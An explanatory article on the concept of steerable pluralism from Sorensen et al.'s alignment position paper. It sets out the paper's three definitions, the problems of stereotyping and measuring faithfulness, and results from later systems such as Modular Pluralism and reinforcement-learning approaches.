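# Steerable pluralism in Sorensen et al.'s "A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment"

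## What the Roadmap proposes

Steerable pluralism is an AI model's ability to answer a question from a specified perspective and reflect that perspective faithfully. The perspective might be a moral theory, a political school, a single value such as loyalty, or the outlook of a group of people. The term comes from *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024), which Taylor Sorensen and Yejin Choi, then both at the University of Washington, wrote with ten coauthors from Washington, Stanford, MIT and the Allen Institute for AI. They circulated it in February 2024 and presented it that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Vienna. The Roadmap is a position paper made up mostly of definitions and argument, with one small experiment.

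Alignment is the work of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Sorensen et al. object that most alignment work proceeds as if everyone's intentions and values were the same. They call a system pluralistic if it can represent a diverse set of values and perspectives, and they define three ways for a model to do this. One is steerable pluralism, and the other two are Overton pluralism (giving the whole range of reasonable answers) and distributional pluralism (giving each answer as often as some population gives it).

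### Language models and preference training

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. At each point in that text, the model estimates which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. To write a reply, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The pick is usually partly random, so the same question can produce different replies.

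A prompt is the text a model receives at the moment of use, including the question and any instructions, examples or background that someone adds. It changes what the model computes for that one reply without changing the trained model.

After the first stage of training, a model continues text fluently but follows instructions badly. Post-training is the further training that turns it into a usable assistant. Developers typically show the model examples of good replies, then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate or compare the model's replies, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. Developers then adjust the language model so that its replies earn higher predicted ratings.

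The Roadmap traces the problem to the reward model, which gives each reply a single number. Suppose six raters in ten prefer reply A to reply B. The reward model learns to score A a little higher, and a language model tuned hard enough towards that score gives A nearly every time. The four raters who preferred B may have had a consistent reason, but the score doesn't record it. In *Pluralistic Alignment*, a guest lecture at Stanford, Sorensen (2025) gave a toy example of this: when people ask for a random number, models almost always pick 7, because 7 looks the most random to raters and the training rewards the top answer every time.

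### The case against a single target

Sorensen and colleagues say that preference training implicitly fits models to an "average" preference and treats variation between people as noise when it is signal. Averaging is appropriate when raters disagree because some of them were careless, but when they disagree because they hold different values, it discards the information a developer would need to serve either side.

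Sorensen's doctoral dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), which includes the Roadmap as a chapter, links the standard practice to value monism, the view that some single objective is safe to maximise. Value pluralism is the contrary view that there are many values and they don't all reduce to a common measure. Sorensen sides with pluralism, but the practical case doesn't depend on that position, because even a convinced monist can grant that a system's users disagree with one another and that many of them will want help on their own terms.

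Sorensen et al. argue for steerability on the grounds that a model so heavily aligned to one outlook that nobody can move it to another is not useful to people who don't share that outlook. They point to earlier findings that many language models lean toward male, White, American, liberal and wealthy perspectives. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "Silicon Valley default". This lean is not enough to support the argument, because every model needs some default when nobody specifies a perspective, and a lopsided one does little harm if users can easily change it. The argument also needs evidence that they can't. For that, Sorensen et al. rely on a 2023 comparison of model answers with American opinion surveys by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues. Sorensen et al. take it to suggest that conditioning a model on a perspective is "far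 from solved".

### Three definitions

"A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" defines steerable pluralism in terms of a set A of steering attributes, which are properties or perspectives that somebody wants the model to reflect. The paper's examples are groups of people with a shared culture, philosophical or political schools of thought, and particular values. A member of A can also combine several attributes. A response y to a query x faithfully reflects an attribute a if y "is consistent with, or follows from" a. A model M is steerably pluralistic with respect to A if, for a query x and an attribute a in A, the output M(x, a) faithfully reflects a.

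Two things about this are easy to miss. One is the phrase "with respect to A". No model is steerably pluralistic full stop; it might do well on the major ethical theories and badly on the outlook of Japanese pensioners. (Which attributes belong in A is a separate decision, and the authors accept that developers will want to rule some out.)

The definition's phrase "consistent with, or follows from" combines a looser standard with a stricter one. The sentence "thoughtful people disagree about this" is consistent with nearly every attribute but follows from hardly any, so a model could meet the looser standard while saying very little. Later authors have read the requirement strictly. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, make fidelity to the stated condition the central criterion and warn that a change in the output does not establish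 it. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of decision-making in organisations, goes further and requires the model to adopt the policy behind the answers, beyond mimicking their surface features. The Roadmap's definition sets a condition only on the response y, not on how the model arrived at it.

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time. The Roadmap defines a correct answer as one that somebody can conclusively verify, or that an overwhelming majority of people from all backgrounds would accept. A reasonable answer is one that has suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or that significant swaths of the population would accept. Developers may add restrictions, such as safety, on what counts as reasonable. The window W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers to a query x. A model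 M is Overton-pluralistic if it outputs that whole set, M(x) = W(x), either as a list or as one reply that synthesises the answers.

Distributional pluralism needs a reference population G. A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to G if, for a prompt x, it is as likely to give any response y as G is:

P_M(y | x) ≈ P_G(y | x)

This is a property of the model's probabilities, or of many replies to the same question, so nobody can check it by reading one reply.

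The definitions differ in what the model receives. An Overton-pluralistic or distributionally pluralistic model receives only the query. In the distributional case, an evaluator later compares the model's answers with G, which the model may never be given. Only the steerable definition adds a second input, a, and whether a model satisfies that definition depends on how it uses a.

### One question, three kinds of answer

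The Roadmap illustrates its definitions by asking whether governments may moderate public social media. Whether it is wrong to eat meat works just as well as an example, and survey data are available for it. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* lists 1,764 answers from a 2020 poll of academic philosophers on whether eating animals and animal products is permissible in ordinary circumstances. About 47% chose only omnivorism (both are permissible), 24% vegetarianism (animal products but no meat) and 16.5% veganism (neither). The remaining 12.5% gave some other answer or endorsed more than one.

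An Overton-pluralistic model sets out the omnivore's, the vegetarian's and the vegan's positions, with the reasons for each. It fails if it leaves out veganism, argues for only one position, or includes a position outside the Overton window. Sorensen et al. also worry about false balance, where a reply presents a fringe view as the equal of a widely held one. They suggest that the model could state how much support each answer has.

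A steerably pluralistic model needs someone to supply an attribute, such as a utilitarianism that counts an animal's suffering as heavily as a person's. A faithful reply would then say that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong because the suffering it causes outweighs the pleasure of the meal. The model could fail by ignoring the attribute and giving a balanced survey of views, which would be a success under Overton pluralism. It could also begin as a utilitarian but drift back to its default and conclude that diet is a personal choice. Or it could reach the right verdict through reasoning that doesn't follow from the attribute, such as that animals have inviolable rights.

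If the attribute is instead the view that moral duties hold only between human beings, the faithful reply is that eating meat is not wrong in itself, though it may be wrong where producing it harms other people. A model that gives the same verdict for both attributes has failed on at least one of them. Different verdicts show that the attribute affects the model's answer, but not that either answer is faithful.

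With the surveyed philosophers as G, a distributionally pluralistic model should defend omnivorism in about 470 of a thousand runs, vegetarianism in about 240, veganism in about 165, and something else in the rest. It fails if it defends omnivorism every time, even though that is the most popular single answer. It also fails if it splits its replies evenly between the three main positions. Philosophers are an unusual group, and the shares would be different for a sample of cattle farmers.

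### Where the kinds combine and where they conflict

The kinds of pluralism overlap when the attribute is a group of people. Sorensen and colleagues note that a hard question may have only one faithful answer under an ethical theory. Members of a group, however, may disagree with each other. If a user asks for professional philosophers' view on eating meat, the most common answer is "omnivorism", but giving only that answer would misrepresent more than half of them. Sorensen and colleagues suggest an Overton window for the group, which here means a reply covering the positions philosophers hold. Another option would be to match the share of the group that holds each position, which makes the target P_G(y | x), where G is the group the user names.

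Wu and Bodhwani organize their survey by such pairings, combining each kind of pluralism with the people whose judgments define success. Up to mid-October 2026, they found 16 entries for steerable pluralism towards a country or subgroup and 15 for distributional pluralism. They found none for Overton pluralism within a country or subgroup, the combination that the Roadmap suggested. Their entry rules were strict, so the gap may be smaller than these counts suggest.

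A model that matches a whole population's answers may still fail when steered to a group within it. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' answers still predicts the correct overall split of 50–50, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

Conversely, a reliably steerable model can provide the material for an Overton answer if someone steers it to one perspective after another and collects the results. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) suggests this use for its own system, which predicts subjective judgments.

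The Roadmap says that a single model may not be able to satisfy all the definitions, and it names one pair that may conflict, Overton and distributional pluralism. The eating-meat example makes the reason fairly clear. Few people recite every reasonable position when asked for their opinion, so a model that always does so cannot match how often people give each answer. The Roadmap names no such conflict for steerable pluralism, and the extra input that steerable pluralism uses offers a way around one. A model could survey the views by default and adopt a single perspective when a user asks for it.

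### What the paper assumes about prompting

The definition says that the model is "conditioned on a" but doesn't specify how. Typing "answer as a utilitarian" into a chatbot is one way, but the definition doesn't require prompting. The Roadmap adds only that there must be a way to condition the model at inference, meaning when it is used.

Sorensen et al. list several ways to steer a model. Developers can describe a group to the model, give it a learned user embedding (a list of numbers that represents one person's tendencies), or attach a module that predicts a group's responses from a few examples. In discussing benchmarks for trade-offs between objectives, Sorensen et al. add custom instructions and controllable decoding, which shifts the model's choice of tokens towards a goal as it writes. They note that controllable decoding often performs worse than methods that train the model, and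 that nobody had explored it for pluralism. Because M stands for "a model or system", a language model with added components can meet the definition of steerable pluralism, as can a language model alone.

Sorensen et al. commit to very little about prompting itself. They write that language models "may have a degree of steerable pluralism via prompting" and that this needs further evaluation. Their own experiment bears on distributional rather than steerable pluralism, because it compared survey data with the spread of multiple-choice answers from models before and after post-training. The prompts named no country, group or value, even when the models' answers were compared with those of people in one country. The appendix mentions using examples to "steer" the models, but this means getting them to reply with the letter of an answer.

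Later wording puts more emphasis on prompts. In an October 2025 lecture, Sorensen defined a steerable model as one that reflects particular values or perspectives "when prompted", though the same slide also lists embeddings as a way to steer the model. The difference matters when interpreting test results, because a model that fails to adopt a perspective described in a prompt might still adopt it with worked examples or an added module, and the resulting system would count as steerable under the Roadmap's definition.

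## Which perspectives a model is asked to adopt, and how they are described

What makes an answer faithful depends on whether the attribute is an ethical theory, a single value, a group of people or one person.

A single value settles much less about a hard question than an ethical theory, which may allow only one faithful answer. Loyalty gives a student a reason not to report a friend who cheated in an exam, but it doesn't determine how much that reason weighs against fairness to the other students who took it, or whether the student also owes the school some loyalty.

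Members of a group may disagree, as the surveyed philosophers did about meat. One person usually has one answer at a time, though it may change. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, used a survey in which 2,058 people answered some questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. They measured how far each person's answer was from the average answer to that question. About 61% of the variation in those differences was stable across the two occasions, and the rest was noise that no description of a person could predict.

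It is easy to ask a model for one kind of attribute and get another. *Labels have Human Values* sorts people's judgments into "value groups" in three ways: by the reasons people gave, by an expert list of basic human values, or by traits such as age, ethnicity and location. The paper acknowledges that the demographic groups are only proxies for values. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, prefer to describe roles. They treat a hospital administrator as a position with duties, limits on authority, permitted sources of evidence and conditions for handing a decision to someone else, none of which follow from the administrator's age or sex.

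### Who decides which attributes are acceptable

Sorensen and colleagues want models that people can steer to many attributes "within an acceptable range", and they give hate speech as an example of what to exclude. They admit that drawing the boundary is subjective and may be arbitrary, and the Roadmap doesn't say who should draw it.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel had already described this difficulty in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). People hold reasonable but contrasting beliefs about value, so building AI on one moral doctrine imposes it on everyone who rejects it. Gabriel concludes that the task is to find a fair way of choosing principles rather than the true moral theory. Steerability removes some of the need for shared principles, since users with different doctrines can each have their own answers. But shared principles are still needed to set the limits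 on steering, where one rule has to apply to all users.

The purpose of a request also matters. A history teacher may want a faithful reconstruction of how a slaveholder defended slavery, but someone else could use the same text as propaganda. Ratto and colleagues suggest that a system can treat an oppressive perspective as a risk or an objection to consider, without giving it an equal voice. This approach suits a system advising on a decision better than one helping the teacher.

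Developers can also narrow the range of perspectives without banning any. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that commercial pressure for consistent, scalable products favors a single coherent pattern of answers, and that differences between people get smoothed over unless institutions commit to preserving them.

### Caricature and flattening

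The Roadmap also warns that a broadly defined attribute can stereotype people or flatten their views. It suggests sometimes testing attributes in combination, for example by looking at Black women as well as at Black people and women separately.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured stereotyping by comparing four models with real survey respondents. They used ten questions from the General Social Survey of Americans and sixteen from the World Values Survey, covering 63 countries. For about 100 respondents per question, they gave each model the person's demographic profile and asked for an answer. For Americans, the profile listed age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. They then calculated the percentage of variation in answers that each trait explained. 0% means every group has the same average answer, and 100% means knowing someone's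 group tells you their answer exactly.

One question is whether it is better for everyone if the man achieves outside the home and the woman takes care of home and family. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real Americans' answers, but 60–69% of the variation in the models' answers.

That is one of the most extreme results. The median excess across questions and traits was roughly 3 to 14 percentage points, leaving out runs in which models often failed to give a usable answer. You'd expect some excess from a model that always picks a group's most common answer, because doing so erases disagreement within the group. But the excess persisted when Chen and colleagues asked for a probability for every possible answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also exaggerated more than the smaller Haiku 4.5 in both surveys. Later models may do better, but this comparison gives no reason to think that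 greater capability alone will fix the problem.

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared answers from 3,200 people across 16 identities with those of four models from 2023. They found that the models' answers varied less within each group than people's did. For some identities, the models' answers were also closer to outsiders' imitations of the group than to what its members wrote. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 focused on being unable to see the crowds at the border.

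A loss of variety within groups fits Chen and colleagues' result, since it makes group membership look more decisive. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) is harder to reconcile with that result, because it found that models often give very similar answers for groups whose human members differ substantially. But it looked at pairs of groups chosen because they disagree strongly, whereas Chen and colleagues included questions on which real groups barely differ. A model that misplaces the differences between groups could produce both results by understating large differences and inventing others. Sonnet's answers on the World Values Survey give this reading some support, since it picked the wrong group as the most extreme in 72% of comparisons.

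The wording of a label is another problem. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) drew prompts from 47 papers and found that the prompts differ in how they assign the role and in the words they use to signal a demographic group. When Chen and colleagues rewrote a bulleted profile as a sentence, about 9% of the Claude models' answers to the American questions changed, compared with 1–3% when an identical prompt was run twice.

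A model may match a group's answers to individual questions without having picked up the group's outlook. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) examined which answers go together, such as valuing family and respecting authority. They tested a small model, Phi-3, with prompts for ten demographic groups, and compared it with versions trained on text from forums where members of those groups answer questions. The trained versions matched the answers to individual questions better, and the prompted model did slightly better on the connections between answers, but neither came close to the connections found in human answers.

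### A label, a written profile or past judgments

Developers who want a model to represent one person can go beyond listing demographics by describing the person's values in writing or showing the model some judgments the person has already made.

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) compared all three in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, using six datasets that covered political opinions in the US and the UK, hate speech, toxicity, moral judgments and preferences between chatbot replies. One language model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a value profile, a plain-language description of the values that might explain them. A second model, trained for the task, used the profile to predict that person's other ratings. For comparison, the researchers trained versions of the second model that received the person's demographics, the past ratings themselves, or nothing about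 the person.

They measured the information in a description by how much it reduced the second model's loss, a penalty that grows when the model gives the person's actual rating a low probability:

information = loss without the description − loss with it

Suppose the loss is 1.00 with no description, 0.80 with past ratings and 0.86 with a profile. The ratings reduce the loss by 0.20 and the profile reduces it by 0.14, so the profile keeps 70% of the information. In the experiments, the best profiles kept more than 70% on each of the four larger datasets; the other two were too small for firm conclusions. These percentages are shares of what the second model could extract from the ratings, which may be far less than everything that shapes a person's judgment. In one of the four datasets, ValuePrism, each "rater" is a named value, right or duty, so only the other three provide evidence about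 actual people.

Demographics generally gave a small, statistically insignificant improvement, except in the survey of American political opinions, where political affiliation predicted answers well. For toxicity, the useful division was between people with high and low tolerance for offensive language, and both groups were demographically mixed.

Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, give further evidence for using past judgments. Their system was the overall winner of a competition to predict how individual raters would label text. Its prompt contained the rater's demographics and, on average, 16 to 35 of the rater's earlier labels, depending on the dataset. Sorensen and Choi removed parts of the prompt to see what each contributed. The table gives prediction error, so lower is better, and the scales differ between rows.

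| What raters judged | Full prompt | No demographics | Only one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 0.289 | 0.295 | 0.305 |
| Sarcasm | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.185 |
| Whether two questions are paraphrases | 0.119 | 0.122 | 0.216 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.270 | 0.268 | 0.321 |

Cutting the examples to one significantly increased the error on all four datasets. Dropping demographics made a significant difference only for irony, where the difference was slight. Sorensen and Choi didn't test the system without examples, so examples may contribute more than the table shows. The tasks are also a poor guide to moral and political perspectives, because there is little reason to expect a person's age or nationality to predict how they judge a paraphrase.

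Past answers are less useful when they concern a different topic from the question being predicted. Ahn and colleagues also analysed another team's GPT-4.1 predictions of individuals' answers in 18 further studies. The predictions explained 0.1% of the variation in how individuals departed from the average answer when the model had no description of the person, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with a full record of the person's earlier surveys. In the survey that people took twice, predictions were much better for questions about support for policies than for other questions. So a description's relevance to the question may matter more than its length.

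Which description of a user works best also depends on the model's size. *SynthesizeMe!* (Ryan, Shaikh et al., 2025) tested how well prompted models predict which of two chatbot replies a user prefers, where guessing scores 50%. A 3-billion-parameter model scored higher with the user's demographics (55.0%) than with examples of their past choices (51.7%), while a 70-billion-parameter model scored higher with past choices (57.8%) than with demographics (53.9%). Personas written from the past choices did no better than demographics with either model. All these scores are close to chance, partly because the researchers had selected comparisons on which automated judges disagreed.

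There are reasons besides accuracy to prefer one description over another. People can read a value profile and correct it, which is hard to do with thirty ratings. Sorensen and colleagues also point out that people choose their values to some extent but not their birthplace, so a profile that someone endorses may be a fairer basis for representing them. But a profile inferred without their involvement is a guess about private convictions, and several different sets of values could explain the same ratings.

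### Perspectives as weights

A perspective can also take the form of numbers. Suppose an evaluator scores a model's feedback on manuscripts for candour, *a*, and for tact, *b*. One editor cares mostly about candour and another mostly about tact:

f1 = 0.8a + 0.2b

f2 = 0.2a + 0.8b

The Roadmap calls these trade-off functions (or "commensurating functions"), because they combine several objectives into one number. It proposes a trade-off steerable benchmark, a test of whether one model can both achieve high scores and shift its priorities on request. If F is the set of trade-off functions and M_f is the model when steered towards f, a possible score for the benchmark is

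Σ f(M_f), summed over every f in F

If a model reaches (a, b) = (0.9, 0.4) when steered to f1 and (0.5, 0.9) when steered to f2, it scores 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80 with the first editor and 0.10 + 0.72 = 0.82 with the second, for a total of 1.62. A model that stays at (0.7, 0.7) regardless of the request scores 0.70 with each, for a total of 1.40.

The Roadmap also defines what it means for a model to be steerable to F. For every f and f′ in F,

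f(M_f) ≥ f(M_f′)

The condition requires a model steered to a function to score at least as high on that function as when it is steered to any other. The first model passes. On f1, it scores 0.80 when steered to f1 and 0.58 when steered to f2. On f2, it scores 0.82 when steered to f2 and 0.50 when steered to f1. The fixed model also passes, because it scores 0.70 whichever function it is steered to and the condition allows ties. The condition therefore excludes models that steer the wrong way but allows a model that doesn't steer at all.

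The benchmark score separates these two models, but it mixes steerability with general quality. A fixed model at (0.85, 0.85) would score 1.70 and outscore the steerable model. A simple fix is to count only the gain from steering, f(M_f) − f(M_f′). The steerable model gains 0.22 and 0.32, while any fixed model gains zero.

### Values that resist weighing

Many value pluralists would reject trade-off steerable benchmarks because they consider values such as liberty and equality incommensurable, meaning there is no fact about how much of one is worth a given amount of the other. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that these benchmarks, along with most of machine learning, are incompatible with that view.

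*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) defines monism as the view that a single value explains the value of everything and can be ordered on a cardinal scale. Each trade-off function produces such a scale. A model that can be steered to many such functions can serve users with different priorities, but it still treats each user's values as reducible to a single number.

Keeping the objectives separate only delays the problem. Researchers can report the Pareto frontier, the set of options where improving on one objective means losing on another, without ranking those options. *The Specification Trap* (2025) grants that this improves on a single score but argues that a system must still pick one option when it acts. The system can use an implicit weighting, break the tie arbitrarily or ask a human every time, which doesn't scale. The paper extends the argument to values written as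 principles in ordinary language, because someone still has to decide what to do when two principles conflict in a particular case.

Steerable pluralism partly answers this objection by leaving the choice to the user. Someone can put candour before tact in one review without believing that a given amount of one is worth a fixed amount of the other, much as people choose between careers they can't rank. This defence works for a choice about a particular case, but it is weaker when a user sets the weights once and the model applies them to thousands of cases the user never sees.

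Ratto and colleagues object to relying on users to steer a model by instruction. This approach assumes that somebody already knows what they value, and they argue that the assumption fails when values are incomplete, in conflict or still being negotiated. Drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, they propose designing steering as deliberation. Several AI agents would take different roles, make claims backed by evidence and answer one another's criticism. The exchange would end with a synthesis, an arbitrator's decision or a referral to a human. People could then inspect how the system reached its conclusion and challenge it.

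The proposal is better suited to a hospital deciding how to allocate beds than to a student who wants a utilitarian reading of a case. Ratto and colleagues leave building and testing such a system to future work. It would still need steerable models, because a deliberation between a patient advocate and an administrator is worth little if the model playing the advocate reverts to its default view.

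## How faithfulness is measured, and how prompting compares with purpose-built systems

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* uses faithfulness scores for individual attributes to measure how steerable a model is. The looser half of its definition of faithfulness, that an answer be consistent with the attribute, is easy to test because an evaluator only has to look for a contradiction. To judge whether an answer follows from the attribute, the evaluator needs evidence, from a source other than the model under test, of what the attribute implies for the question. The quality of that evidence limits how good the scores can be.

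### Moving closer to the evidence

When the attribute is a group of people, the obvious evidence is how members of the group answer the same question. Wu and Bodhwani propose comparing the model's error before and after steering:

Δ = D(P₀, P_H) − D(P_S, P_H)

P_H is the distribution of answers in the group, P₀ is the model's distribution when nobody specifies a perspective, and P_S is its distribution when steered to the group. D measures the distance between two distributions. A positive Δ means that steering moved the model's answers closer to the group's.

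Suppose 70% of a group would answer yes to a question, and a model answers yes 40% of the time by default. With only two possible answers, D can be the gap between the two percentages, so the default error is 0.30. If steering raises the model to 60%, the error falls to 0.10 and Δ is 0.20. If steering raises it to 100%, the error is still 0.30 and Δ is zero. The second shift is three times as large as the first but doesn't improve accuracy, because the model now overestimates how many would say yes and treats the group as unanimous.

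Δ has to be read alongside the remaining error. A model that moves from 40% to 45% gets a positive score but is still 25 points short, and a model whose default already matches the group has no room to improve. Wu and Bodhwani also want the improvement to hold when the prompt is reworded and to leave the model's unrelated abilities unchanged. Steering should change little on questions where groups barely differ. This requirement guards against the stereotyping that group labels can cause.

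A survey can't show how often a model steered toward a value such as loyalty should answer yes. For a value or a role, Wu and Bodhwani say only that the evidence must suit the condition. In practice, this means relying on someone's judgment of what the value or role implies.

A model can give the right answers without following the policy it is supposed to apply. *Whose Alignment?* reports that, in one of the domains it studied, models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how closely they followed the policy. A model that doesn't follow it closely may give wrong answers in cases the test doesn't cover.

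### What the usual datasets count as correct

Much of the work on steerable pluralism uses the same two datasets. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced ValuePrism, the dataset of values, rights and duties that was also used in the work on value profiles. Later papers usually call the dataset itself Value Kaleidoscope. In a typical test, a model receives a situation, such as lying to protect a friend's feelings, and a value, such as honesty. It must classify the value as supporting the action, opposing it, or potentially doing either.

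People wrote the 31,000 situations as queries to an online demo. GPT-4 generated the 218,000 values, rights and duties attached to them, along with a label and a written explanation for each. Sorensen and colleagues had people check a tenth of the data, and all three annotators accepted the label in 87% of cases. The annotators saw GPT-4's explanations as they judged, which may have made them more likely to accept the labels. A high score on this test therefore shows that a model's judgments match GPT-4's labels, which people mostly found reasonable, but not that they would match the judgments of people who hold the value.

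OpinionQA has better evidence about people. It contains 1,498 questions from Pew Research surveys, with the answers broken down by American demographic group. The dataset comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), the comparison by Santurkar and colleagues that the Roadmap relied on. That paper compared whole distributions of answers. The systems described below use a simpler score, which gives a model credit for matching the group's most common answer.

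That score can't detect the caricature. In the example above, the group's most common answer is yes, so the model that says yes 60% of the time and the model that says yes every time both get full marks. A model that says yes 45% of the time gets none because its most common answer is no, even though it is closer to the group than the model that always says yes. High accuracy on OpinionQA shows that a model can identify a group's most common answer, but not that it reflects how much of the group disagrees.

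### Borrowing a comment from a specialised model

Shangbin Feng, Sorensen, Choi and colleagues built a system for all three kinds of pluralism in *Modular Pluralism* (2024). They trained six versions of a small language model, each on news or social media from the political left, centre or right. When a user asks for a perspective, each of these "community" models writes a comment on the question. The main model picks the comment that best reflects the requested perspective and uses it to write the answer. The main model needs no retraining, and developers can add another community model for a group that the existing ones represent badly.

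On Value Kaleidoscope, the system raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 60.0% to 73.0%. The gain for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 was much larger, from 21.0% to 52.2%, but without the system, that model was barely doing the task. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the three labels so that common labels don't dominate, was 33.0%, about what a model would score by always giving the same label.

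The comparison with prompting is harder to interpret. For their "prompting" baseline, Feng and colleagues told the model to make sure its response "reflects diverse values and perspectives", which is a request for Overton pluralism. In the steering tests they added a line that named the value or the group, so they were asking for one perspective and for many at the same time. They didn't test asking for the one perspective alone.

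Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) came closer to doing so in *VITAL*. They assembled a benchmark of health questions, with steering tests drawn from Value Kaleidoscope and OpinionQA. They told models to reflect "the specified value, right, or duty", then ran Modular Pluralism on the same questions. The table shows accuracy for GPT-3.5 Turbo in both studies. The questions differ between rows, so the useful comparisons are within a row.

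| Test | Plain model | With prompt | Modular Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values, original study | 60.0% | 65.9% | 73.0% |
| Values, health questions | 65.6% | 69.8% | 47.0% |
| Surveys, original study | 53.1% | 48.9% | 56.4% |
| Surveys, health questions | 54.5% | 58.6% | 48.7% |

The change of prompt may explain why prompting did better on the health surveys, but it can't explain why Modular Pluralism fell well below the plain model. A likelier reason is that the community models were trained on political news and social media, so their comments on organ donation or pain relief were of little use. Shetty and colleagues read some of the comments written for their Overton tests and found that all of them lacked relevant values such as autonomy. A main model given poor comments may do worse than one given none.

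Shetty and colleagues tested eight post-trained models. On the value questions, Modular Pluralism beat both the plain model and the prompt for only three of the eight models, all versions of Llama 2 that scored below 35% on their own. The system seems to have helped most when the main model was too weak to do the task, which has become less common since 2024.

### Training on the answers

Another approach is to train a model for the task, as Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) did with two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*. The model receives a question and a perspective, writes out its reasoning, and then chooses an answer. It gets a reward of 1 if the answer matches the dataset's label and 0 otherwise. The model makes several attempts at each question, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely.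 Unlike RLHF, this method needs no reward model, because a program can check each answer against the label.

Zhang and colleagues compared their trained model with the same model before training, a version trained to answer directly, and GPT-4.1, a much stronger commercial model that was only prompted.

| Model | Value Kaleidoscope | OpinionQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, prompt only | 62.4% | 53.5% |
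| Llama 3 8B, trained to answer directly | 77.1% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4.1, prompt only | 76.5% | 66.3% |

A small trained model beat GPT-4.1, a large prompted model, on both datasets. But the small model had trained on thousands of labelled examples from the same dataset as the test, and GPT-4.1 had seen none. The version of Llama that learned to answer directly showed about three quarters of the improvement, so most of the benefit came from the labels and less from reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs labelled data from the domain where people will use it, so a developer with no record of what a group thinks about a new subject can't train this way. Modular Pluralism doesn't need such data.

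The lead on Value Kaleidoscope also depends on how one counts. On balanced accuracy, GPT-4.1 was slightly ahead, with 72.3% against 71.6% for the trained Llama. Zhang and colleagues also report scores for only those cases where the value clearly supports or opposes the action, and from these it is possible to work out how each model did on the rest. The trained Llama got about 89% of the clear cases right and GPT-4.1 about 81%. On the cases labelled as going neither way, GPT-4.1 got about 54% and Llama only about 37%. Training made the small model better at taking a side and left it worse than GPT-4.1 at recognising when a value doesn't settle the matter. (On OpinionQA the trained model's lead grew on this measure, to 74.5% against 49.0%.)

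A further doubt is that the trained Llama's written reasoning matched its answers less often than GPT-4.1's did. Zhang and colleagues gave another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the situation and the reasoning but not the value or group, and had it work out which answer the reasoning led to. It arrived at GPT-4.1's actual answer about 96% of the time on both datasets, and at the trained Llama's 77% of the time on Value Kaleidoscope and 70% on OpinionQA.

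Zhang and colleagues read twenty of the mismatches and found that the reasoning weighed several points of view, which they take as a sign of pluralism. That would suit an Overton answer, but a user who asks for one perspective wants to see how the answer follows from it, and the reasoning often didn't make this clear. The reward checked only the final answer, so nothing in training pushed the reasoning to support it.

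### Scoring candidates against a profile

With both prompting and training, the language model picks the final answer. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula to pick it instead. The system starts with several candidate answers and a target profile, which lists attributes and the desired level of each from 0 to 1. For each attribute, the language model reads a definition and five similar scored examples, writes a short justification, and scores all the candidates side by side. The formula then selects the candidate whose scores are nearest to the target.

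Suppose the target is 1.0 for care and 0.2 for respect for authority. One candidate scores 0.8 and 0.5, and another scores 0.4 and 0.1. Their distances from the target are

√(0.2² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.36

√(0.6² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.61

so the system picks the first. A user can see which scores led to the choice, and the system can reuse the same scores for any other profile.

A profile of this kind sets a target for each attribute, whereas the Roadmap's trade-off functions use weights. A target of zero on authority means that the user wants an answer that goes against it, while a weight of zero means that authority doesn't matter to the user. The distance formula also treats equal misses on different attributes as equally serious. Adams and colleagues suggest adding weights in future work.

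The tests compared the scoring system with a prompt that described the target profile in words, using two human-annotated datasets. One has answers to moral questions, labelled for six moral concerns such as care, loyalty and fairness, and the other has chatbot replies rated for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the scoring system chose the best-matching answer to the moral questions 58.9% of the time, against 54.8% for the prompt. On the chatbot replies, the figures were 68.4% and 57.2%. The second dataset offers only two replies to choose from, so guessing would score 50%. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the prompt scored only 52.0% on this dataset.

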